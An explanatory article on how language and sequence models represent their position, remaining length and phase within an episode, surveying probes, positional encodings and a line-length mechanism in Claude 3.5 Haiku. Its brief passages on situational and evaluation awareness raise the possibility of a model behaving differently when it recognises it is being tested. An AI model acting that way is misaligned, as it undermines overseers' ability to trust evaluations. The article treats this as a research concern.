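# How sequence models track progress and phase within an episode

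## What it means for a model to know where it is in an episode

A sequence model is a computer program that takes in data in order and predicts what comes next. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are sequence models, and so are models that continue a chess game from a list of its moves. Almost everything they process has a beginning and an end, whether it is a story, an answer, a game or a chat, but usually nobody tells the model when the end will come. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for information about how far along they are, and at what, if anything, the models do with it.

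Researchers study how models track their progress for several reasons. Companies that serve language models to many users at once want to know early how long an answer will run because they have to reserve memory for it (Wang, Qian and colleagues, *Robust Length Prediction*, 2026). In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) wanted to show a progress bar to people waiting for a long piece of reasoning. People who test models for safety worry that a model that can work out its own circumstances, including its place in a run, might behave differently under test than in use.

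### How a transformer carries information forward

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, write the work of one layer as a sum:

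new h = old h + Attention(old h) + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector at a token, and h′ is that vector after the attention step adds its output. Each layer adds its output to a running total at each token, called the residual stream. The stream's value at one token and one layer is a hidden state. If an early layer adds information to the stream, such as a rough count of the tokens so far, later layers can use it.

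After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One of these tokens, the end-of-sequence token, marks the end of the text. To generate text, the software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws the end-of-sequence token.

In models that generate text this way, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the 400th token depends only on tokens 1 to 400. This restriction determines which facts about an episode could be available to the model and which it could at best estimate.

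### Episodes, and four things to track in them

An episode is a bounded run of a model's activity with a start and an end. A document runs from its first token to its last, and its author fixed the length before the model processed any of it. An answer begins after the user's prompt and lasts until the end-of-sequence token, unless it hits a length limit first. A game starts from the initial position, and its natural unit is the move. In a conversation, the unit is the turn, one message from either side, and the user usually ends the episode. In an agent run, the model works on a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. The run ends when the model reports that it has finished or when a budget of steps, tokens or time runs out.

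These differences affect what an estimate of an episode's end would measure. For a document, it would be where someone else's finished text ends; for an answer, where the model's own output will end; and for a conversation, when a person will stop replying. Episodes can also be nested. If a user opens a chat by pasting in the last chapter of a novel, then near the end of that message the chapter is almost over, but the conversation has barely begun and the answer has not started. Anyone who reports that a model tracks its progress therefore has to say which episode they mean.

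Let t be the number of tokens, moves or turns so far, and T the episode's total length. A model might then track:

- elapsed position, t;
- remaining length, T − t;
- progress, t/T, a number from 0 to 1;
- phase, a label for a qualitatively distinct stage, such as a chess opening or the closing turns of a conversation.

No formula gives the phase of an episode, so a researcher has to supply a rule for assigning the labels. The rule need not follow the step count. One chess game reaches an endgame after 25 moves, while another is still in its middlegame at move 40. Remaining length is also harder to label when an episode is cut off before its natural end. In *How Much is Left?*, a study of answer length, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) discarded every answer that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens. T is unknown for those answers, and treating the limit as the end would have trained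 their estimator to guess too low.

The four quantities no longer determine one another when an episode can continue in more than one way. For example, a model that has written 400 tokens of an answer could continue it in three different ways.

| Tokens written | Tokens still to come | Total length | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 400 | 800 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 0.25 |

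The text so far is the same in every row, so the hidden state at token 400 is too, and no method of reading that state can correctly return 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. The model could in principle compute elapsed position exactly, because it depends only on the past. Remaining length and progress are estimates, and some of their error would remain however good the model or the measuring tool became, because the text so far doesn't determine when the episode will end.

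The best estimate of progress depends on how it is scored. If the three continuations are equally likely, the average remaining length is about 567 tokens, which puts progress at 0.41. Averaging the three progress values directly gives 0.52, and using the median continuation, 400 tokens, gives 0.5. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues use the first method, defining progress as the length of the text so far divided by the sum of that length and the expected length of the continuation. Wang and colleagues show that the median is the best estimate of remaining length under mean absolute error, the average size of the error regardless of direction. Raising a guess from a to a + 1 changes the expected error by 2P(L ≤ a) − 1, where L is the true length, so raising it reduces the expected error as long as less than half of the probability lies at or below a.

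A model can give answers of very different lengths to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues had two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer each prompt 16 times under fixed settings. For six example prompts in mathematics, coding and long text, the longest answer was between 1.98 and 4.03 times the length of the median. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports the same heavy-tailed pattern, with a few answers running very long, in 100 answers to each of 1,000 real chat prompts.

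Uncertainty shrinks once an answer is under way. For each of three models, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cut mathematical reasoning off at 3,000 points and had the model continue eight times from each one. The progress values implied by the eight continuations differed from their mean by an average of 0.065 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 0.027 for the largest, Qwen3-4B. The spread in the table above is thus much wider than is typical for this kind of reasoning. Continuations may well vary more in chat, where the user's prompt constrains the answer less.

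### Why next-token prediction rewards an estimate

Developers train a language model mainly by adjusting it to give higher probability to the token that came next. This training does not require the model to report a count or a percentage, but estimating position still helps it predict the next token whenever some tokens are more likely late in an episode than early. The end-of-sequence token is the extreme case, since it occurs only at the end.

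At every step, the correct probability for the end marker is the chance that the episode ends now, given the text so far and given that it has not ended yet. Suppose every answer in the training data had exactly 500 tokens, including the end marker, and nothing in the wording indicated when the answer would end. A model that kept count would assign the end marker a probability of 0 for the first 499 steps and 1 at the last. Without a count, the best a model could do is assign 1/500 at every step, which would add about 10 bits of prediction error per answer. This is small compared with the error from predicting several hundred ordinary words, but it recurs in every training example.

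Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, tested how having to predict the end of a sequence affects a network's hidden states. They trained pairs of small networks on strings of balanced brackets, and only one network in each pair had to predict the end-of-sequence token. That network's hidden states spread out according to position in the string much more than its partner's did. On strings about ten times longer than any in training, the networks that had learned to predict the end scored 0.60 to 0.68 at closing brackets correctly, compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for the others. These were recurrent networks, an older design that passes a single state from one token to the next, so the result may not hold for transformers, but the experiment largely isolates the effect of the training signal.

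The partner networks still tracked length a little. Newman and colleagues suggest this is because every string has to end with all its brackets closed, so closing brackets become more likely near the maximum length. Ordinary tokens can therefore carry a weak version of the signal that the end marker carries.

Word use in human stories also shifts as the plot advances. Lancaster University's *Authors' 'Invisible' Words Reveal Blueprint for Storytelling* describes a computer analysis of nearly 40,000 fictional narratives. Articles and prepositions were concentrated at the start, where writers set the scene. Pronouns, auxiliary verbs and adverbs became more common as the plot moved on, and words such as "think" and "believe" increased towards the climax. A model that estimates the story's stage could adjust its predictions to match, but it might not need that estimate, because the nearby text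 could be enough. For example, once a text has introduced a house, "it" becomes more likely at any stage of the plot.

More generally, the best possible predictor of a process has to keep an up-to-date belief about the process's hidden state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on processes whose hidden states they knew, and could recover these beliefs from the residual stream with a linear function. The beliefs contained information about the entire future, beyond the next token. If being close to finishing is part of a writer's or chess player's state, a good enough predictor should come to represent it. How precisely a real language model does so has to be measured.

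### The instruments

The standard tool is the linear probe. Researchers run a model over many episodes and store its hidden states. They pair each state h with the quantity of interest, which is known once the episode is over, and fit a weighted sum, w·h + b, to predict that quantity without changing the model. They then score the probe on held-out episodes. For a number such as remaining length, the usual score is mean absolute error. For a label, they often report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect.

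A probe's error means little without a baseline. Merzouk and colleagues illustrate this with a toy answer whose true remaining token counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A probe that reads the hidden state at each token predicts 6, 3, 4 and 1, for a mean error of 1.0. A countdown that starts from one estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one per token gives 9, 8, 7 and 6, for a mean error of 5.0. A constant prediction, the median of the whole dataset, has a mean error of 5.5. Beating the constant shows that the hidden state contains some information about length, while beating the countdown also shows that states in the middle of the answer add information that was not available before it began.

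For progress, the baseline to beat is elapsed position divided by a typical length. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that a probe fitted to progress labels can partly decode token position and expected length rather than how much of the problem remains. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds a comparison with a randomised copy of the model, because a probe can decode a good deal even from random features.

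Another danger is that the probe itself learns the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. On the real task, naming parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3. On the random labels, the linear probe fell to 71.2 percent, while the hidden-layer probe still reached 92.8. The gap between a probe's two scores is its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe. This higher selectivity is the main reason most work on progress uses linear probes.

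The control has to be adapted for remaining length, which is not a property of a word. Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the true counts, either across answers or among the positions of a single answer, and trained the same probe on the shuffled pairs. A probe that does as well on shuffled counts as on real ones has found nothing in the model. But shuffling breaks the hidden state's link both to remaining length and to everything correlated with it, including elapsed position, so a probe that only reads position will also pass. Detecting such a probe requires either a position baseline or a set of episodes in which position and remaining length vary independently.

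Probes leave the model alone. Steering and ablation interfere with it. To steer, researchers add a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, and watch whether the output changes as predicted. The vector v can be a probe's weights, or the average hidden state late in an episode minus the average early on; α sets the strength. Ablation removes something. To delete the direction w that a probe has found, one subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

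h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

A related method, activation patching, copies part of a hidden state from the model's run on one input into its run on another. If copying the part associated with being "nearly finished" makes the model end its answers sooner, that part affects its output.

Unlike these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to choose a quantity in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Its training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the directions. Researchers then inspect the texts on which each direction, or feature, is most active and try to name it. A feature that is active only in the last turns of a conversation could reveal a phase that nobody had thought to label. However, Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50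 percent of the features in a poorly tuned dictionary may rarely or never activate, and that several features can duplicate one concept. The name given to a feature is also a hypothesis, which researchers can test by steering or ablation.

### Decodable, used, and applied to oneself

A probe that can read a model's position in an episode shows that the information is decodable, which is not enough to establish that the model knows its position. It doesn't show that the model uses the information or that the model can apply it to its own situation, which are two separate claims.

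A probe that beats its baselines and controls is enough to show that information can be decoded from a model's hidden states, but showing that the model uses that information requires an intervention. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images and found that decodability and use did not coincide, even within the same model. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the state that belonged to the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

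Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that ablation may change nothing because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, or change a great deal because it damaged something besides its target. In steering experiments, a large enough push along some direction can shorten answers even if the model never uses that direction when undisturbed. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own steering experiment, and also that they did not compare their direction with random ones.

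A model could satisfy both claims and still have no information about itself in any interesting sense. For example, a model continuing a novel may represent that the plot is close to its end and use this to choose its words, but that information is about the novel. To apply such information to its own situation, the model would have to connect it with its current run, for instance by representing that the conversation is about to close or that few steps remain in its budget, and act accordingly.

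Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes it as the skill of picking out which general knowledge is relevant to the model and its context, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions. On this account, it is a matter of degree, can be tested through behaviour, and is unrelated to awareness in the philosophical sense. *Taken out of context* (2023) uses a narrower definition, which requires a model to be aware that it is a model and able to recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. This definition does not cover where the model is in a run, but the broader one can include that as one of many circumstances, along with whether the model is being tested. The ability to recognise the latter is called evaluation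 awareness.

Evidence about situational awareness is hard to interpret, even when researchers have looked for it directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as conflicted. The positive studies it reviews do not separate self-knowledge from pattern recognition. A model may recognise a public benchmark because it memorised the benchmark, and may describe its own behaviour by following a learned template. Similarly, an agent that writes "I am running out of steps" may have estimated its remaining budget or merely reproduced a sentence that often appears late in agent transcripts.

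## How to test for elapsed position, and where transformers get it

Elapsed position is the easiest of the four quantities to test for, because a researcher can label every token with its true position without waiting to see how the episode ends. The basic test is to train a probe to predict t. Interpreting a good score requires knowing where the model got the position. In some models the position is part of the input, so a probe that finds it in an early layer is only recovering information the designers supplied.

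### Position vectors, rotations and the mask

Attention on its own ignores token order. Each token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output at token i is the weighted average of the values. This calculation doesn't use the numbers i and j themselves. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that, as a result, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way when there is no mask. Designers therefore have to supply the order separately.

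The oldest method adds a position vector to each token's own vector before the first layer:

h_i = e(x_i) + p_i

GPT-2 and GPT-3 learn a separate vector p for every position up to a maximum length. The original 2017 transformer instead computed p from sines and cosines of many frequencies, which Li compares to clocks running at different speeds. The fast clocks distinguish neighbouring positions, and the slow ones distinguish distant positions. With either method, the residual stream contains the elapsed position from the start.

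Most open language models since 2022 use rotary encodings instead. These add nothing to the residual stream. They rotate the query at position m by an angle mθ and the key at position n by nθ, using many values of θ for different parts of the vectors. When the model takes the dot product, the two rotations partly cancel:

(R(mθ) q)ᵀ (R(nθ) k) = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k

The rotary formula depends on position only through the distance n − m. Tokens at positions 50 and 100 get the same rotation when each attends to the token ten places back, so the formula gives the model no direct label for absolute position. Some recent designs supply even less position information. According to Li, the attention layers of Kimi K3, an open model from 2026, have no explicit position encoding, and the model's sensitivity to order comes from other layers whose memory fades with each step.

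The causal mask also provides position information, although its only purpose is to stop tokens from attending to later ones. It lets the first token attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and the 400th to 400.

### Counting with the mask alone

Suppose an attention head gives every token it can see the same score. At position t there are t such tokens, so softmax gives each a weight of 1/t. Now suppose that the value is 1 for the token that marks the start of the text and 0 for every other token. The head's output is then

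(1/t) × 1 + (1/t) × 0 + … + (1/t) × 0 = 1/t

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) gives weights for a first layer whose output, 1/t, depends only on the position t. The MLP after it can convert 1/t into t, and the paper proves that later layers can use the result to compute distances between tokens.

The signal weakens quickly. The gap between neighbouring positions is 1/t − 1/(t + 1) = 1/(t(t + 1)).

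| Position t | Head's output, 1/t | Gap to the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Rounding also makes later positions harder to distinguish. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, seven or eight neighbouring positions around t = 1,000 would share one stored value of 1/t. A head of this kind could easily separate the tenth token from the eleventh, but later in the text it would give only a rough estimate of position.

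The construction also needs a token that stands out. *StableMask* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) considers a sequence of identical vectors under rotary or other distance-based encodings. Because the attention weights sum to 1, averaging identical values gives the same output at every position. In practice, most prompts begin with a special start token or an instruction that can serve as the distinctive token. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also argues that a value of 1/t is less useful to a model than explicit position vectors.

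Proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training produces them. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small models without position encodings. These models' attention patterns were most like those of a model with a distance-based encoding and least like those of models with position vectors or rotary encodings. The models may have learned mainly to track distances between tokens.

### Probing models that have no position encoding

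Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained language models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters with no position encoding, alongside models that had one. The largest model without an encoding predicted text almost as well as its counterpart with learned position vectors, with a perplexity of 13.10 against 13.05. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.

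They then froze the 1.3-billion-parameter models and trained a separate probe for each layer. Each probe was a small two-layer network that predicted the token's position from 1,024 possibilities. The score was the average distance between the predicted and true positions. A probe that always predicted the middle of the window would be off by 256 tokens on average.

Haviv and colleagues plot the probe's error at each layer. At the first layer, the probe on the model without encodings did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers it clearly recovered position, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as the probe on the model with learned position vectors. In the last layers the error rose again for every model. The probe was also more accurate near the start of a sequence than later, consistent with the 1/t calculation.

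A nonlinear probe can learn a task by itself, as Hewitt and Liang showed with random labels. Here the first layer provides a useful control, because the same kind of probe could not recover position there, before attention had run. Another comparison suggests that the position information comes from the causal mask. Haviv and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words, with every token able to attend to the whole text. Without position encodings, these models failed to learn the task and had a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 with them.

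Their evidence that the model uses the information is weaker. They shuffled the tokens before a chosen point and found that the average loss on the next token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on word order. But the loss would also rise for a model that tracked only which word followed which, and shuffling doesn't change the number of preceding tokens.

### Similar neighbours

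Chi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers without position encodings carry position information in the variance of the numbers within each hidden state. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) summarises their argument that, in an untrained model, this variance shrinks at later positions because later tokens average over more vectors, which evens out differences.

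Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found another sign of the same averaging. The state at position 20 is built from 20 tokens and the state at position 21 from the same 20 plus one more, so the two tend to point in similar directions. The state at position 5 shares only five tokens with either. To measure this, Zuo and colleagues compared each token's state with the states of pairs of earlier tokens. Their adjacency score is the proportion of pairs in which the nearer token's state is more similar to the current token's. Random states would score about 0.5.

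The experiments used six-layer models of 10.6 million parameters, trained on short tasks such as adding numbers or reversing a string of digits. In untrained models, the score was between 0.47 and 0.49 for the token vectors and at least 0.97 after one layer of attention. The architecture therefore produces the pattern without training. Training weakened the pattern in the upper layers, where the final score fell to between 0.76 and 0.85. The variance signal became even less reliable, dropping as low as 0.43 in the last layer on one task.

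Zuo and colleagues also trained probes on the variance, on the full state and on the state's similarity to the state at the last position. Similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer. A token in the middle of the sequence can't use this similarity to determine its own position, because the mask prevents it from attending to the last token. The last token could in principle use similarity to determine the positions of earlier tokens, but testing whether any model does this would require an intervention, and these experiments included none.

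### Position neurons and position features

Individual neurons can also respond to position. Voita and colleagues (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched the OPT models, a family of up to 66 billion parameters with learned position vectors. They ran each model on 2,048-token stretches of encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, and recorded how often each neuron was active at each position. Let f_p be that frequency at position p and f the neuron's overall frequency. They then calculated the mutual information between activity and position:

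I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

A neuron that is equally active at every position scores 0. Voita and colleagues selected neurons scoring above 0.05, a fairly low threshold that a neuron active on two-thirds of tokens in the first half and one-third in the second would pass. Many of the neurons they found followed position far more closely. Some switched on or off at a fixed position regardless of what the text was about. Others were active in repeating bands of positions, and in the second layer of the smallest model, the bands of ten such neurons were offset so that together they covered every position.

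The banded neurons were the most common kind in models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models had none. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models rely less on absolute position. Alternatively, larger models may spread the information across many neurons, where a search of one neuron at a time would miss it. The researchers also trained a model without position encodings, and it too developed neurons that switched at a threshold, but no banded ones.

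Neurons that track absolute position recur across training runs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had a close match in the other models, including neurons that track absolute position.

Sparse autoencoders recover position in GPT-2 as well. In the smallest GPT-2, the input to the first layer is just a token vector plus a position vector, so one can generate every possible input and see which features respond. The position score of a feature is its average activation over all tokens in the vocabulary, taken at each position separately, and then the highest of those averages:

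score = max over p of [ mean over tokens v of f(v, p) ]

In one dictionary of 24,576 features, only about 50 scored high, and most of those responded to a range of neighbouring positions, not just one. A feature that was always active would also score high, so the test must also check that the averages change with p. The dictionary was trained on texts of 128 tokens, which limits its use for testing long episodes. Beyond that length, features for early positions became active again, and features for particular words responded to the wrong words.

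GPT-2 and OPT receive position vectors as input and, as expected, contain neurons and features that respond to them. These findings show what a position signal can look like, but they are now mostly of historical interest because rotary models don't receive position vectors and have to get the signal elsewhere.

### Tests on rotary models and newer designs

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for absolute position in three families of rotary models: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They first predicted attention scores from distance alone, with a free parameter for every distance so that distance could explain as much as possible. Then they added the two tokens' absolute positions and measured how much more variance the prediction explained. On 256-token Wikipedia passages, the average gain was between 1.4 and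 1.8 percentage points. In Llama, random tokens gave nearly the same result as real text, which rules out the explanation that passages simply use different words at their openings.

Almost all of the effect was at the beginning. For the first five positions, absolute position explained a further 25 to 31 percent of the variance. It explained less than 2 percent between positions 25 and 50, and about 0.3 percent after position 200.

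Ruscio and colleagues traced the effect to the causal mask and the residual stream. When they removed the mask, between 9 and 35 percent of the effect remained, depending on the model. They attribute the part that disappeared to the mask, though the models were trained with it and may behave oddly without it. The remaining effect came from the residual stream, partly through the first token. With the mask in place, that token can attend only to itself, so if every text opens with the same start marker, its state is always the same and gives later tokens a fixed reference point. In one Llama model without the mask, replacing the start marker's vector removed 40 percent of the remaining effect at the first five positions.

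In the same study, removing the single direction that best predicted position reduced the effect by only 3 percent, while switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads reduced it by 17 percent. Ablating one probe direction, the simplest intervention available, would therefore leave most of this signal in place, so a null result would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use position.

*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports results from probing for position in models that read in both directions, and so have no causal mask. The probes explained 99 percent of the variance in the first layers of models with position vectors, but never more than 32 percent in models with rotary encodings. This fits the view that rotary language models get much of their information about absolute position from the causal mask.

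The most recent models may have less information about elapsed position. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) tested 22 open models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, on questions about lists of 20 items, such as which box holds the hat. They copied hidden states from one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that the model's answer would show whether it looked up the item by its place in the list or by its content. Lookup by place was the most common method in all 13 models that use the same rotary encoding in every layer, and in none of the nine that vary the encoding between layers. Its share of the classified answers ranged from 22 percent in the smallest Gemma 4 model to 65 percent in one Qwen 2.5 model.

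A comparison of models with 665 million parameters and the same training points to rotary encodings as the cause. Removing them from the layers that attend to the whole text, while keeping them in the layers that see only a short window, halved the ratio of lookups by position to lookups by content. Probes also found weaker information about position in the modified models. Because the experiment intervenes on hidden states, it is evidence that models use information about position as well as contain it. However, position here means an item's number in a list, which is closer to counting moves or turns than to counting tokens.

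Neither study establishes how precisely a current model could track its position thousands of tokens into a long run. Ruscio and colleagues measured attention scores instead of a probe's error in tokens, and their longest texts had 768 tokens.

### What a token counter leaves open

Even a perfect reading of t may measure position in the wrong episode, because the t available through the mask is counted from the first token in the model's context, which may be the start of a long set of instructions. If an answer begins at token 3,000, its elapsed position is t − 3,000. At that point the 1/t signal already changes very little from one token to the next, and it changes even less as the answer continues. A head could restart the count by spreading its attention only over tokens since a particular marker. Models do keep local counts of this kind, such as the number of characters since the last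 line break, but each one needs its own test.

A count can also seem to predict the end of an answer when the answers in a dataset are too similar in length, even though it contains no information about the end. Suppose the lengths are evenly spread between 450 and 550 tokens. Subtracting the count t from 500 then predicts the remaining length with an average error of only 25 tokens, without using any information about the particular answer. If the lengths run from 100 to 900, the same rule is off by 200 tokens on average. Many position experiments use windows of one fixed length, so elapsed position exactly determines both remaining length and progress.

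Phase is also confounded with elapsed position. Nearly every chess game is in its opening at move 5, and most games that reach move 60 are in their endgame, so a probe that reads only the move number will often classify the phase correctly. Similarly, a probe for evaluation awareness may be detecting only prompt length if test prompts tend to be longer than ordinary ones.

Comparing hidden states at the same t from episodes that have different lengths, or are in different phases, controls for the step count, because a probe that reads only the count will give the same answer for all of them.

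## How one model computes its distance from the end of a line

A line of text is a very short episode, and in fixed-width text its end is largely predictable. Email archives, source code and court rulings often keep every line within a set number of characters, so a language model trained on them can improve its predictions by tracking how full the current line is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, from a count of characters to the space remaining and then to the prediction of a line break.

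To make their test texts, they removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. The number of characters already in a line therefore doesn't determine how many remain. After 42 characters, a 45-character line has three left and a 150-character line has 108. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

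### What the model has to work out

In the study's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide. The current line is 42 characters long, ending in "called", and the likely continuation is "aluminum." That takes ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop, but only eight remain, so the line has to end.

None of these numbers appears in the input. Each token reaches the model as a vocabulary entry, without a character count. The line width isn't stated either, but earlier lines constrain it, because the last word of each line fit and the first word of the next would not have fit on it. Haiku represents the four quantities it needs in different places.

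| Quantity | Value in the example | Where Haiku represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Characters used | 42 | At each token, from the first layers |
| Line width | 50 | At the line-break tokens |
| Characters remaining | 8 | At each token, from about a third of the way through the layers |
| Length of the next word | 10 | At each token, in the late layers |

Gurnee and colleagues first found these quantities in a dictionary of 10 million features. They had trained it with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. For the "aluminum" text, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features raise or lower each other's activity. They used the graph as a rough outline of the computation and filled in the details by studying individual attention heads.

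### Counting characters with attention

The vector that Haiku assigns to each token before the first layer contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers add up these lengths. The heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simplified head. It gives a small, fixed weight α to every token since the last line break and the rest of its attention to the line break itself. The line break contributes nothing to the output, and each other token contributes its length c. After j tokens, the output is

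αc₁ + αc₂ + … + αc_j = α × (characters since the line break)

This head restarts its count at every line. Unlike the 1/t signal that a head can get from the causal mask, its output also grows by the same amount with every character, so late positions are as easy to distinguish as early ones. However, the attention weights must sum to 1, which limits how far the head can count. A head with α = 0.05 can count at most 20 tokens, or roughly 90 characters of ordinary text.

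Haiku's real heads are cruder, and each covers only part of the range. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends to the line break and adds evidence for a count between 5 and 20 characters. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Its default estimate is then about 40 characters, since a line long enough for this has around eight tokens of about five characters each. The head shifts this estimate down if the tokens it attends to are shorter than average, and up if they are longer.

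In the example, 42 characters would be about nine tokens of average length, so this head would start from 40 and adjust. Other heads switch away from the line break earlier or later. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, meaning that their prediction accounts for 93% of the variation in the count. Adding six heads from the second layer raises R² to 0.97. The second-layer heads work similarly, but they can also use the first layer's estimate.

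### Why the count lies on a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after these two layers predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku nevertheless doesn't store the count along a single direction, where 84 characters would be twice as far along as 42.

Ten features in the dictionary track the character count, and each is active over a limited range. At the word "called", two of them are active, one covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Dictionaries of three sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one dictionary.

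To find the shape underlying the features, the researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions accounted for 95 percent of the variance among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages follow one continuous curve, the manifold of the paper's title. The curve looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. The ten features sit at intervals along it, and combining the two or three that are active at a given count approximates the points between them.

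A helix shows how a linear probe can do so well on a curved representation. On a spiral staircase, a person's height tells you which step they are on, but not which way they are facing. A probe that reads only height would score almost perfectly but miss the turning, which Haiku uses to compare the count with the width.

The curve also makes better use of the available space. Suppose each extra character moved the hidden state a distance δ along one straight line. To keep 41 distinct from 42 despite noise, δ would need to be reasonably large, and the vector for 150 characters would then be 150δ long. Transformers rescale their vectors before each step, which would remove much of the difference in length between counts. Giving each count its own direction instead would take 150 dimensions that the model could use for other things. On a curve in six dimensions, all the vectors can have similar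 lengths while those for neighbouring counts still point in noticeably different directions.

Packing a long curve into a few dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The vectors for nearby counts are similar and those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, but at still greater distances the similarity rises again. They reproduced ringing in a simulation without language, in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest. This suggests that ringing results from the small number of dimensions and has no separate function.

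The count at this stage is approximate. The researchers trained a classifier to choose among the 150 possible counts, and its root mean squared error was five characters. An error of that size could easily reverse the decision in the example, where the word is only two characters too long. The error is probably smaller at a count of 42, because the features are more finely spaced at low counts. The representation also becomes sharper over the next few layers.

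### Comparing the count with the width

The model then compares 42 with 50 using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, which rotate one curve until it lines up with the other.

A simplified version in two dimensions shows why a curve helps. Place each count i on a circle at the angle iθ, and each width k at the angle kθ. If a head rotates the count forward by ε steps and takes the dot product with the width, the score is

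cos((k − i − ε)θ)

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain (k − i = ε). This holds at any width, so the same head can detect the end of a 50-character line and of a 120-character one. This wouldn't work if i and k were represented as points on a straight line, because their product would keep growing as either number grew, with no peak where the two are close.

A single circle would barely distinguish neighboring counts, though. With 150 counts spread around it, the angle θ between neighbors is 2.4 degrees, so being off by one character lowers the score only from 1 to 0.999. The extra dimensions of Haiku's curve allow the score to peak more sharply.

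Measurements of the real heads are consistent with this explanation. The researchers trained one set of probes for the character count and another for the line width, then compared the two sets of directions. In the residual stream, the direction for each count was most similar to the direction for the equal width, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. After the directions passed through a boundary head's query and key matrices, the highest similarities were almost 1, and each count best matched a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

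At the word "called", the query carries a count of 42, and the key at the previous line break carries a width of 50. A boundary head tuned to a gap of about eight attends strongly to that line break, which signals that the end of the line is near.

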